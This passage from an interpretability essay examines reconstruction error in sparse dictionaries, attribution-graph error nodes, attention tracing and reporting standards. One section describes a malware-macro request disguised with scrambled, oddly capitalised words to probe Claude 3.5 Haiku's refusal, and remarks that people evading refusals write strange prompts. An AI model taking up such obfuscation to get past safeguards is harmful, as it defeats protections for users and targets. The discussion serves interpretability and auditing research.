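Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% unexplained outside the dominant direction. The correction factor is about 33 for GPT-2, where $w_1$ is 0.97, and 4.6 for Gemma-2-2B, where it is 0.78. In some models the large values occur mainly at the first token. Excluding that token lowered the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen. Engels and colleagues used only tokens after position 200, which keeps the large first-token values out of their results for models like Llama.

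The same direction also provides a clear case of error introduced by the SAE. An SAE can rebuild the direction from several features that each point partly along it, with their other components canceling out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important. Yet on average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important in the affected models had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The damage from removing a feature can therefore come from disrupting this cancellation rather than from removing a concept that the model uses.

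Delisle and Tan's solution is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred between runs. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of it must have another source.

### Removing error nodes from a circuit

Another way to test whether the error matters is to remove it and see what the model can still do. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used separate SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer, and gave each SAE's error its own node. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the errors made up 1–15% of the variance.

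Circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma recovered most of the performance on the task, but those circuits could include error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the models and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. Removing only the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage.

Some of this difference follows from where the SAEs are placed. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything earlier layers wrote at that token, so removing its error deletes whatever it missed from the stream. An MLP error node holds only part of one layer's contribution, so removing it leaves the rest of the stream intact. The result therefore doesn't show that residual-stream SAEs are worse than the others.

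The errors alone were not enough for the task either. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by removing just a few nodes from a circuit, even with every error left in place. Both the labelled features and at least some of the error were therefore necessary.

The circuits the researchers interpreted by hand were much smaller than those needed for good performance. They had 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21. The researchers chose thresholds that kept the number of nodes manageable and faithfulness above 0.2. The published diagrams therefore account for about a fifth of the performance lost when every node is set to its average, even though some of their nodes represent reconstruction error. The scores also exclude the first third of each model, where many features respond to particular words that differ between the examples used to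 find a circuit and those used to test it.

### The AI Safety Camp study

The most detailed study of what error nodes do in a circuit is *What is the functional role of SAE errors* (Kutsyk, Hua et al., 2025). It examines prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which Gemma-2-2B has to prefer "go" to "goes". In the circuit that Marks et al. had published for this task, the error nodes at the last word formed a chain, mainly influencing one another for many layers. The error at layer 17 then strongly influenced a "plural subject" feature at layer 18, and after that the errors mattered much less.

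The team proposed that the errors held unfinished versions of such features. The idea comes from Anthropic's work on cross-layer superposition, where several layers compute a feature together, each adding part of it to the residual stream. Suppose four layers each add 3 units of a feature, and an SAE activates the feature only above 8. The SAEs after the first and second layers would leave 3 and 6 units in their errors, and the feature would first appear after the third layer, at 9. The graph would trace the feature mostly to error nodes, though those nodes held no separate concept.

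#### What the average hid

Before testing this, the team found a problem with the circuit faithfulness score. Its denominator is the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one. On prompts where the model scores the two verbs almost equally, that gap is close to zero and faithfulness can become huge. If the full model scores 0.5, the fully ablated model 0.4 and the circuit 1.4, faithfulness is 10. Averaging this prompt with nine others at 0.5 gives 1.45.

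For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, the average over 50,538 prompts was 0.833. When the team kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model's logit for the right verb exceeded its logit for the wrong one by more than 4, the average fell to 0.526. The remaining scores had two peaks. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the other half, so very few scored near the average.

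Outliers probably don't explain the whole drop. Most came from prompts where the model's preference was between −1 and 1, but a cutoff of 4 also removes many other prompts. The circuit may work less well when the model is confident. The outlier problem also doesn't apply directly to the scores Marks and colleagues report, because they define faithfulness as a ratio of averages rather than an average of ratios. Their definition avoids most of the extreme values, but it would hide two peaks in the distribution just as an average of ratios does.

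#### Removing errors and restoring features

The team took the residual-stream error nodes at the last word in all but the last two layers and replaced them with their averages, using the filtered prompts. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored the most important features to their values from the normal run, one range of layers at a time.

| Features restored | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|
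| None | 0.13 |
| "Plural subject" feature at layer 18 | no improvement |
| Top 25, up to layer 18 | about 0.6 |
| Top 25, up to layer 19 | about 0.75–0.9 |
| Top 3, up to layer 21 | about 1 |

The ranges began at layer 16, but restoring layers 16 and 17 alone made little difference. A group of about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 brought back most of the performance. The original hypothesis, that the errors mattered because of one feature, was wrong.

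This shows that much of the errors' effect passes through those features. It is weaker evidence of what the errors contain, because the restored values come from a run in which all the errors were intact. The result at layer 21 is the least informative. The model may already have computed which verb to use by that layer, so restoring a few features could simply supply that answer.

To find which errors mattered most, the team removed them in groups of adjacent layers without restoring anything. Among groups of four layers, removing the errors at layers 14–17 did the most damage, and removing groups that started at layer 18 or later had little effect. With groups of eight, removing the errors at layers 11–18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. Restoring features up to layer 21 made up for the loss of the error at layer 24, the second-to-last layer, but no range of features made up for the loss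 of the error at the last layer.

These experiments are all vulnerable to self-repair. When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so a small drop in performance doesn't show that the part was unimportant. The errors after layer 18 may therefore affect the output more than the tests suggest. Self-repair could also explain why removing eight layers of errors did so much more damage than removing four, since fewer intact components were left to compensate. The team considers its conclusions preliminary for this reason.

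### Competing explanations

Unfinished features would explain why the errors matter up to about layer 18 and then stop mattering. Ordinary missing features would also explain it, if the model used them to compute the features at layers 18 and 19. Kutsyk and colleagues think this second explanation is less likely, because about 12 SAEs in a row would have to miss something needed for a very common task.

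The 12 misses aren't independent, which weakens that objection. The residual stream carries whatever one SAE misses to the next layer, where a similar SAE is trained with the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A signal too small to be worth a feature at layer 8 may still be too small at layer 12. If the same vector simply stayed in the stream, we would also expect a chain of errors that mainly influence one another.

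The team also considered whether the errors contain redundant mechanisms that the model learned early in training and never discarded. The large drop in faithfulness counts against this, since removing a redundant mechanism should do little harm while the main one still works.

A reader of the study suggested that removing the nonlinear part of the error might make later layers fail simply because it leaves them with an activation unlike any they normally receive. But replacing an error with the one from a matching prompt, in which the subject is singular instead of plural, shifts the model towards the other verb, so the errors must carry some information about the subject. Both explanations could be partly right, and repeating the restoration experiment with the linear and nonlinear parts separately would help to tell them apart.

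The team hoped to test cross-layer superposition more directly with a crosscoder, a dictionary that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once. If a feature was unfinished at layer 15, the crosscoder should detect an early form of it there. But too many of the crosscoder's features were dead, and the team stopped before running the test. Anthropic's crosscoders found features spread over many layers, but Anthropic noted that a feature could also be complete at one layer and only amplified at the next.

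In a separate experiment, the team tested whether the errors contain logical combinations of simpler features, such as "exactly one of these two statements is true". Linear classifiers trained on the error initially outperformed those trained on the whole residual stream, but the advantage disappeared when the team switched to a better training method, so the experiment was inconclusive.

### From SAE errors to transcoder error nodes

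All these experiments used SAEs, whereas the error nodes in an attribution graph come from transcoders. A residual-stream SAE's error is what it fails to reconstruct from everything the model has written so far at that token, while a transcoder's error covers only the output of one MLP. The fall in faithfulness to 0.13 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing the error nodes from a transcoder graph. The MLP error nodes that Marks and colleagues removed are a closer match, and removing them lowered faithfulness less.

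Even that comparison is imperfect, because a transcoder, unlike an SAE, doesn't receive the output it has to reconstruct. Its error can therefore include computation it failed to learn as well as features it has no room for. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts also means something different for a transcoder. The linear part of an SAE's error suggests missing features, whereas a linear map from a transcoder's input to its error would show how much of the missing output a linear function like the one in a skip transcoder could supply.

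A transcoder graph cannot show a chain of errors like the one in the agreement circuit, because its error nodes have no incoming edges. If the errors at layers 11 to 17 passed a signal along, the graph would show them as separate sources instead of one continuous path.

Some of these warnings also apply to transcoders, which tend to leave out weak or rare features. A few huge values can make their reconstruction scores misleading, particularly in early layers, since Delisle and Tan trace those values to early MLPs. An average score can also hide the difference between two groups of prompts, whichever dictionary produced the graphs.

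Unfinished features might be less of a problem for CLTs, since one CLT feature can write to the outputs of several layers. But its encoder reads only one layer, so it still has to recognise the feature from what is present there. Comparing the error nodes of a CLT and PLTs on the agreement prompts could test this. If the errors contain unfinished features, the CLT should have less error in the layers just before those features appear. If it does, an intervention would still be needed to rule out that the CLT reduced the error by skipping a step.

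## Single cases: prompts where the graph did not show the mechanism

It is hard to say in general what error nodes contain, but it can be easy to see which step is missing from a single graph. Ameisen and colleagues published several graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku that failed to explain its answer. In one, error nodes take the place of the important step. Others omit the model's choice of where to attend, or a feature that stayed inactive. Neither omission counts as error, so the graph scores don't reflect it.

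### A refusal hidden by error nodes

One prompt is a disguised request for malware. It asks for an office macro and describes what the macro should do in scrambled words with irregular capitals, including "pASWORdS" and "EtEIaFTxLRS", an anagram of "exfiltrates". Haiku refuses. The graph contains refusal-related features on the tokens that begin the assistant's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

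Several explanations fit this graph. Haiku may have unscrambled the words and recognised an attempt to steal passwords. It may have reacted only to "pASWORdS", which is almost readable as it stands, or it may treat any garbled request as suspicious. If garbling alone causes the refusal, Haiku should also refuse a scrambled request for a harmless macro, and it might comply with the harmful request if it were disguised without garbling. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right, but rewording the prompt could test them.

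We should expect a dictionary to do badly on unusual text. The letters of "exfiltrates" have almost 10 million possible orders, even without changing capitals, so a dictionary of 30 million features couldn't give each scrambled word its own feature. The language model can't memorise them all either, so if it can read such words, it must use a more general procedure. The dictionary would need features for that procedure, but they would reduce the training error only on rare text. The model has also almost certainly learned from far more text than the dictionary, which was trained on about 16 billion tokens, so it may have skills that the dictionary had little chance to learn features for.

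This matters for safety analysis because people who want to get around a model's refusals have a reason to write strange prompts. An auditor may therefore care most about the prompts that the dictionary represents worst, and an average score on ordinary text wouldn't show how poorly it represents them. Some adversarial prompts can still be traced. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Haiku, traced a different jailbreak and found competing circuits for complying and refusing. One success and one failure are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that unfamiliar text is a bigger obstacle than hostile intent.

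### Attention that the graph takes as given

Readers can tell that something is missing from a graph dominated by error nodes, but not when frozen attention hides the missing part. In one prompt, the first sentence mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and the second breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output, so a reader learns only that the model said "Sally" because the name appeared earlier.

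That is true but doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. Researchers had already explained this in small attention-only models, where induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could be seen as a step backwards from that work.

The scores can't reflect this omission, because an edge through attention counts in full regardless of what caused the head to attend there. They would be the same if something entirely different had caused the model to pick "Sally".

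A reader who knows about induction heads can guess what is missing from the previous example, but the gap is harder to fill in a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and another path runs directly from the letter. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the only difficult part of the question.

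Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers guessed that the model copies the letter "B" onto the tokens for 1945, marks that option as correct and attends to it when answering. They also considered that the model might instead give "B" and "1945" a shared label and use it to attend directly back to the letter.

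A graph that otherwise works well can also miss the part of a mechanism that works through attention. In the 18-layer model's graph for the acronym "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence on the output. The team suspects that it acts mostly by changing attention patterns, so a word with little influence in a graph may still have been important to the answer.

### Features that matter because they are off

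An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features. If one feature completely suppresses another, the suppressed feature has no node, even when the output depends on it staying inactive.

This happens when Haiku recognises a name. In chat format, it answers that Michael Jordan's sport is basketball, but when asked about the unknown "Michael Batkin" it responds with an apology that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These appear to be on by default, because features active in any human-assistant conversation excite them. Features for unfamiliar names also excite them, while in the Jordan prompt, features for known names and known answers suppress them.

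Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +6 from the default features and −7 from the "known answer" features. Its pre-activation is −1, so it stays off and all its outgoing edges are zero. Leaving it out therefore doesn't change either graph score. The "known answer" features may also look unimportant, or even be pruned, because their main effect is on a node that isn't in the graph.

The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names and looking for features that were active in at least one of each pair. They could then add those features to the graph. But choosing a suitable comparison requires some idea of what to look for, and a main attraction of attribution graphs is that a researcher can start without a hypothesis.

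Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that would switch on if someone removed a single active one. This search would find the feature in the example above, since removing the −7 contribution leaves +6. It would fail if two features each contributed −7, because removing either would still leave −1. Suppression by several features seems likely for famous people, since Haiku has features both for known entities and for known answers.

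The omission matters for explaining false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a well-known paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, and that suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. This suggests that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name and treated the question as answerable. A default graph for the false title might explain why that title was plausible, but not why the model gave a title at all.

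The account of this circuit is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to cause a refusal.

### How often the method worked

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though the rate is difficult to quantify precisely. This estimate is their impression of their own work, not a measurement on a fixed set of prompts, and it depends on what they found satisfying. It also doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of Haiku's computation, because even in the successful cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic's public summary of the research makes the same point about short, simple prompts.

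The published case studies come from the successes, and the researchers call them a "biased sample". The case studies therefore probably underrepresent mechanisms in Haiku that depend on unusual text, attention or suppressed features. The researchers ran their interventions after choosing the cases, but they fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring the results, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit an intervention. The results still don't show how often a graph for another prompt would pass the same test.

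In a study of rhyming poems, researchers looked for features for a planned rhyme word on the line break before the line that ends with it. They found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the planned word, so not finding these features is not evidence that Haiku plans only sometimes.

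The same ambiguity limits safety audits. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem should change an auditor's opinion only modestly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an audit would detect the mechanism 25% of the time if it were present and would never raise a false alarm. An audit that found nothing would lower the probability only to about 7.7%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 1.1%.

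### Explaining why a head attends

The success rate dates from March 2025. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added a way to trace attention but does not give an updated rate.

An attention head compares the position that is looking for information (the query) with each position it could read from (the keys). Write $x_q$ and $x_k$ for the residual stream at the two positions. In a standard head, the score before normalisation across positions is

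$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. A sparse autoencoder writes each stream as a sum of features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e$$

Substituting this into the score and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of components. One term might pair a "first name" feature on the query side with an "Aunt" feature on the key side, and its size is how much the pair adds to the score. The researchers call these terms QK attributions, sort them by size, and read the largest.

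With 50 active features at each position, a single attention head has 2,500 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Reconstruction error can also enter from either position. If features and bias account for 80% of what the head reads at each position, and all the terms have the same sign, only 64% of the attention score comes from terms without error.

To find out which heads matter, the researchers also calculate how much each one contributes to an edge. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

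$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $O_h V_h$ is the map that determines what the head copies, and $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight between the two positions. This calculation is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can cross many layers. In each layer, the signal can skip attention or pass through any one head, so four layers with 12 heads each allow $13^4 = 28{,}561$ routes, before counting the positions in between. The researchers therefore placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses at most one attention layer.

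The method explains attention scores better than attention patterns. A head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for all the other positions, and finding out why those positions received little attention still takes manual inspection.

### What attention tracing recovered

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combine a rule for attending to any name with a rule for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names instead. They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the remaining attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

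This does not explain how the "Sally" token came to carry information about aunts. Kamath and colleagues found that an earlier set of heads connects first names with the titles before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copies the title information to the name. Together, the two steps give the explanation missing from the original graph, but they still don't account for word order, which would matter if the prompt mentioned two aunts.

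The new method also helped with the World War II question. The heads that carry the letter "B" tend to attend to the "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features from option B to another option changed the answer, which supports the earlier guess. But the researchers could only partly trace how the model identified 1945 as correct. The relevant features seem to draw on "1945" in the context of the war and on "end of World War 2" in the question, though error nodes, which represent reconstruction error, obscure what other tokens contribute.

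Two graphs can have similar nodes even when the model reaches opposite answers. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that step. In both cases, the features involved in judging the statement received rather generic inputs from the "banana" token, which didn't explain the different answers.

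The difference was in the attention heads. One set attends when the colour and the object match, and another when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that sums the contributions of all heads would hide the comparison that decides the answer.

### Whether replacing attention adds error

QK attribution keeps the model's own attention heads. Another option is to replace the attention layers with a sparse dictionary, as transcoders replace MLPs. An early attempt in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were "always somewhat messy", probably because the training wasn't well optimised.

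OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, developed a version called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It addresses attention superposition, in which several heads share one function or one head performs several. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, the mechanism missing from the original "Aunt Sally" graph. The model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. OpenMOSS has since built the same kind of replacement for Qwen3-1.7B, and *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia users could generate graphs with it. For each attention feature, these graphs list the feature pairs that explain where it attends.

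Replacing attention with a dictionary adds reconstruction error. When attention patterns are frozen instead, attention passes information between features exactly, so the only errors come from the MLPs. On a 20-token prompt, adding a dictionary for each attention layer would raise the number of reconstruction errors in the 18-layer model from 340 to 700. Kamath and colleagues tried two methods that put sparse features in or after the attention layers, and found that errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They therefore used SAEs on the residual stream, even though this makes effects through MLPs nonlinear.

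Their choice also makes paths longer, because every edge stops at the next layer. Longer paths tend to lower the replacement score, even when the extra steps make a graph more informative. They don't report replacement scores, so we can't tell how their graphs compare with transcoder graphs in practice.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that every transcoder and Lorsa layer in its chess model explained more than 60% of the variance, and that the average length of the error was less than 30% of the average length of the output. Lorsa explained less variance in the middle layers than elsewhere. The two limits are compatible because variance excludes the constant average of the output. An error with 30% of an output's length has 9% of its squared length, but if the average makes up about three quarters of that squared length, the same error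 is nearly 40% of the variance. The error can therefore be substantial, but we can't infer from these results how large it is in a language model. The announcement for Qwen3-1.7B doesn't give error figures.

Researchers can also change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections, then compared ten pruned graphs on simple language tasks. Accounting for 90% of the attention contributions to the edges took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version than in the original. This approach avoids a separate dictionary for attention, but the graphs describe the retrained model, which may not solve a task in the same way as the original.

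## Published practice: what papers report and what a reader needs

Since 2025, researchers have used attribution graphs to study planning, memory, image understanding and mistakes in reasoning. A typical paper gives a pruning threshold, shows a labelled diagram and describes some interventions. In a hand-picked sample of eight papers, a reader often has more trouble finding out how much of the computation the diagram leaves unexplained, or how the diagram compares with graphs for other prompts.

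### Eight papers compared

The sample covers different uses of the method and isn't a systematic review. It can show what clear and unclear reporting look like, but not how common either is.

Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, and Hanna and Ameisen used them to study planning. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, traced how language-model agents store and retrieve facts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to detect faulty reasoning steps from statistics of their graphs. *CodeCircuit* (2026) has a similar aim for code written by a language model. Birardi and Paulo grouped features automatically, and *DifFRACT* studies image generators.

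A dash in the tables means that there is no entry; the information may still be in the paper's appendix or released code.

| Paper | Reconstruction error | Graph scores | Pruning | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 11.5% at L0 88; 21.7% at L0 235 | Completeness and replacement | Averages unpruned; examples keep 80% of node influence | Mean over 260 prompts |
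| Hanna and Ameisen | None in the main text | Share of influence through planning features | 80% of node and 98% of edge influence | Means by model, answer and correctness |
| Mao and colleagues | Top-token match of 97–99% instead | None in the main text | 80% of node and 95% of edge influence | 95% intervals for intervention effects |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | FVU in a plot, at 48 active features per layer | – | Drops edges below a cutoff | – |
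| Zhao and colleagues | – | – | For example, 80% of influence | Classifier results by task |
| *CodeCircuit* | – | – | At most 8,192 features | – |
| Birardi and Paulo | – | Both, for the grouped features | Ungrouped features count as error | Success rates by domain |
| *DifFRACT* | 4–30% for images, 0.1–1.1% for text | Error's share of the target's input | Pruned | Range and mean of correlations |

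| Paper | Prompts behind the graphs | Model used for interventions | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 260 filtered prompts, plus chosen cases | Original | Direct edges and activations as rival predictors |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 1,229 short planning prompts; a subset inspected by eye | Original | Random active features |
| Mao and colleagues | 200 per operation and model, correct answers only | Replacement | Random features from the same layers |
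| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Cases annotated by hand | Replacement, judged by eye | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reasoning steps from three datasets | Replacement | – |
| *CodeCircuit* | Prompts of up to 550 characters | – | – |
| Birardi and Paulo | All ordered pairs in a domain | Original | Random and influential features |
| *DifFRACT* | 86 graphs from its case studies | Original | Features active at the same time |

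The node threshold is the easiest setting to find. Four of the eight papers give 80%, as does *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). But two graphs pruned at 80% can have very different completeness scores.

Figures for how well the dictionary fits the model can be ambiguous. Mao and colleagues tested their replacement models on 150 prompts per model size, and the most likely token matched the original model's on 97.3% to 98.7% of them. That is far above the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues measured on other prompts with another model. But Mao and colleagues don't say whether their replacement models included the stored reconstruction errors. If they did, any mismatches could come only from rounding, and the match rate would not measure how well the dictionary fits.

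The missing detail affects one of their main conclusions. They divide an agent's memory into writing facts from a conversation, managing the stored facts, and reading them to answer a question. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, they found a circuit for managing facts but none for writing or reading them. They cite the 98.7% match as evidence that a poor dictionary can't explain this difference, but that argument holds only if the replacement model ran without error terms. The FVU and L0 would have been evidence that doesn't depend on this detail.

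*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* defines its graph without error nodes but includes them in its description of transcoders, so a reader can't tell whether the final diagrams include the error.

The choice of examples to trace also affects what a graph can show. Mao and colleagues traced only correct answers, and Hanna and Ameisen traced couplets only when the model had produced a rhyme. These choices make sense for studying how a model succeeds, but the graphs don't describe its failures. *CodeCircuit* skips prompts longer than 550 characters to keep tracing manageable, so its results may not apply to longer programming problems.

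Some papers report their weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen include their less successful experiments on Spanish articles. Mao and colleagues say that the late-layer features in their account of writing appeared in 45 of 60 held-out graphs, which is more informative than a single diagram. *DifFRACT* reports a repeat of its colour experiments on another image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Suppressing features chosen from the graph again had fewer side effects than the controls, but it still destroyed a third of the objects.

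Three of the papers describe their interventions as running on a replacement model, which may respond differently from the original. Random controls don't solve this problem, because they run on the replacement model too.

### A minimum report

A reader needs six kinds of information to judge a graph. The table separates published practice from inferences based on the ways graphs can mislead.

| What to report | Source or inference |
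|---|---|
| The dictionary, with its FVU and L0 | Source: Ameisen and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues report both measures |
| Completeness and replacement scores before pruning, after pruning and for the diagram | Sources for the separate parts; inference that a paper should give all three |
| The distribution over all attempted prompts, by task | Sources for splitting results by task; inference that every attempt should count |
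| Where the error is, by layer and token | Inference |
| Predictions tested in the original model, with strength, layers and random controls | Source: Hanna and Ameisen and Birardi and Paulo use random controls; inference that a paper should list every setting tried |
| What the method omits by design | Source: Ameisen and colleagues and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describe such limits |

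#### The dictionary

Papers should report L0, the number of active features, with the reconstruction error and graph scores, because activating more features can improve all of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* plots replacement scores against L0 for 30 prompts. Between 10 and 100 active units, graphs made from one public set of transcoders scored higher than graphs made of neurons, but graphs made from another type of transcoder didn't. Without L0, a reader can't tell from replacement scores which dictionary explains more with the same number of features.

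#### Scores at three stages

Replacement scores for the full graph, the pruned graph and the published diagram show why part of the computation is missing. Write these scores as $R_{\text{full}}$, $R_{\text{pruned}}$ and $R_{\text{diagram}}$. Then

$$1 = \underbrace{(1-R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{pruned}})}_{\text{pruning}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{pruned}}-R_{\text{diagram}})}_{\text{left out of diagram}} + R_{\text{diagram}}$$

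Only the first part lacks an interpretation in terms of features. The subtraction works only if all three scores use the full graph's rescaled edge weights. A program that merges pruned features with error nodes before taking absolute values can produce different totals.

Completeness scores at the same stages don't divide up the output in this way, because each one averages over a different set of nodes.

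#### All attempted prompts

An average can hide a task on which the method fails, just as average circuit faithfulness hid two groups of prompts in the subject-verb agreement study. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by reporting each task separately. Their classifier's AUROC was 92.5% for arithmetic, 75.9% for Boolean expressions and 70.2% for school maths problems. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen faulty step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one.

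An average of 79.5% would have hidden the differences and the fact that the classifiers didn't transfer well. When Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on arithmetic and tested it on school maths problems, its AUROC fell to 57.0%, below the 62.6% reached by a simple method that uses only the model's output scores.

The planning study shows that results can differ even within a task. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article depends on the planned word "accountant". Changing planning features had a clear effect when the correct article was "an" but almost none when it was "a". Only 105 of the 458 examples required "an", so averaging over a set with that mix would reduce the apparent effect by more than three quarters.

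Reporting scores for every prompt takes little extra computation once the graphs exist. A program that prunes by influence has already calculated most of what the scores require. Mao and colleagues used about 160 GPU-hours to produce the 2,400 graphs for their main results, or about four GPU-minutes per graph.

#### The location of the error

Two graphs can have the same replacement score while one has small errors throughout and the other has a large error at the central step. The influence values can distinguish them. Let $v_{\ell,p}$ be the influence of the error node at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$. If the program has traced every feature, then

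$$1-R_{\text{full}} = \sum_{\ell,p} v_{\ell,p}$$

Summing the values for each layer and token shows where the explanation stops. Features that the program hasn't traced should appear separately, because computing their inputs might still explain them.

A large error value between two features in the diagram shows where to investigate first, which a single score for the whole graph can't do. It doesn't prove that a step is missing, because the error may carry the same information as the features, or its effects may cancel out.

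#### Interventions

The report should give the intervention strength because stronger steering doesn't always have a larger effect. Mao and colleagues scaled features linked to writing and reading facts while an agent used its memory. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent normally recalled 83.8% of facts. Multiplying the features by 5 reduced this to 21.8%, but multiplying them by 10 raised it to 86.6%. Readers shown only one of these results could conclude that amplification harms recall or that it helps, depending on which one they saw.

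In the largest model, setting features to zero increased recall from 92.2% to 96.8%, even though the graph had identified them as important to the task. Setting random features to zero changed recall by less than one percentage point at every model size.

Researchers should also say how they chose an intervention's strength and range of layers. Hanna and Ameisen say they found their factors for changing a rhyme, −3 for the old sound and 7 for the new one, by manual search. Researchers who report the best setting should also list the others they tried and run the same search on the random features.

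#### Omissions by design

Even with a perfect dictionary, an ordinary attribution graph leaves out what causes attention patterns and any features that matter because they are inactive. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that an attribution graph can't compute the model's output by itself. An edge records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them.

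Suppose a source has a value of 3 and contributes 6 to its target. The target might always receive twice the source's value, or it might receive 6 whenever the source is active. One edge isn't enough to tell which of these is true in the original model.

Mao and colleagues handle one such limit well by defining "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution within the MLP pathway they traced. Readers therefore know that an undetected circuit could still work through attention.

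### A report for an invented graph

Suppose a 24-layer language model completes "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is" with "sol". Researchers build a graph and publish a diagram in which "Lima" activates a group of "Peru" features, which activates a group for saying "sol". A short report could look like this (all numbers are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | CLT, FVU 24%, 180 active features per token across all layers |
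| Full graph | Completeness 0.82, replacement 0.55 |
| Pruned graph | Completeness 0.70, replacement 0.34 |
| Diagram, 14 features | Completeness 0.45, replacement 0.12 |
| English prompts | 30 attempted; median full-graph replacement 0.52, range 0.31–0.66 |
| French prompts | 30 attempted; median full-graph replacement 0.33, range 0.12–0.49 |
| Location of error | 19 points at layers 6–8 on "Lima"; 11 at layers 16–20 on the last token; 15 elsewhere |
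| Suppression | Original model, layers 9–13, "Peru" group at −1 times its normal value; probability of "sol" fell from 0.62 to 0.21 |
| Suppression control | 100 random groups with the same size, layers and length of change; average probability 0.57, lowest 0.44 |
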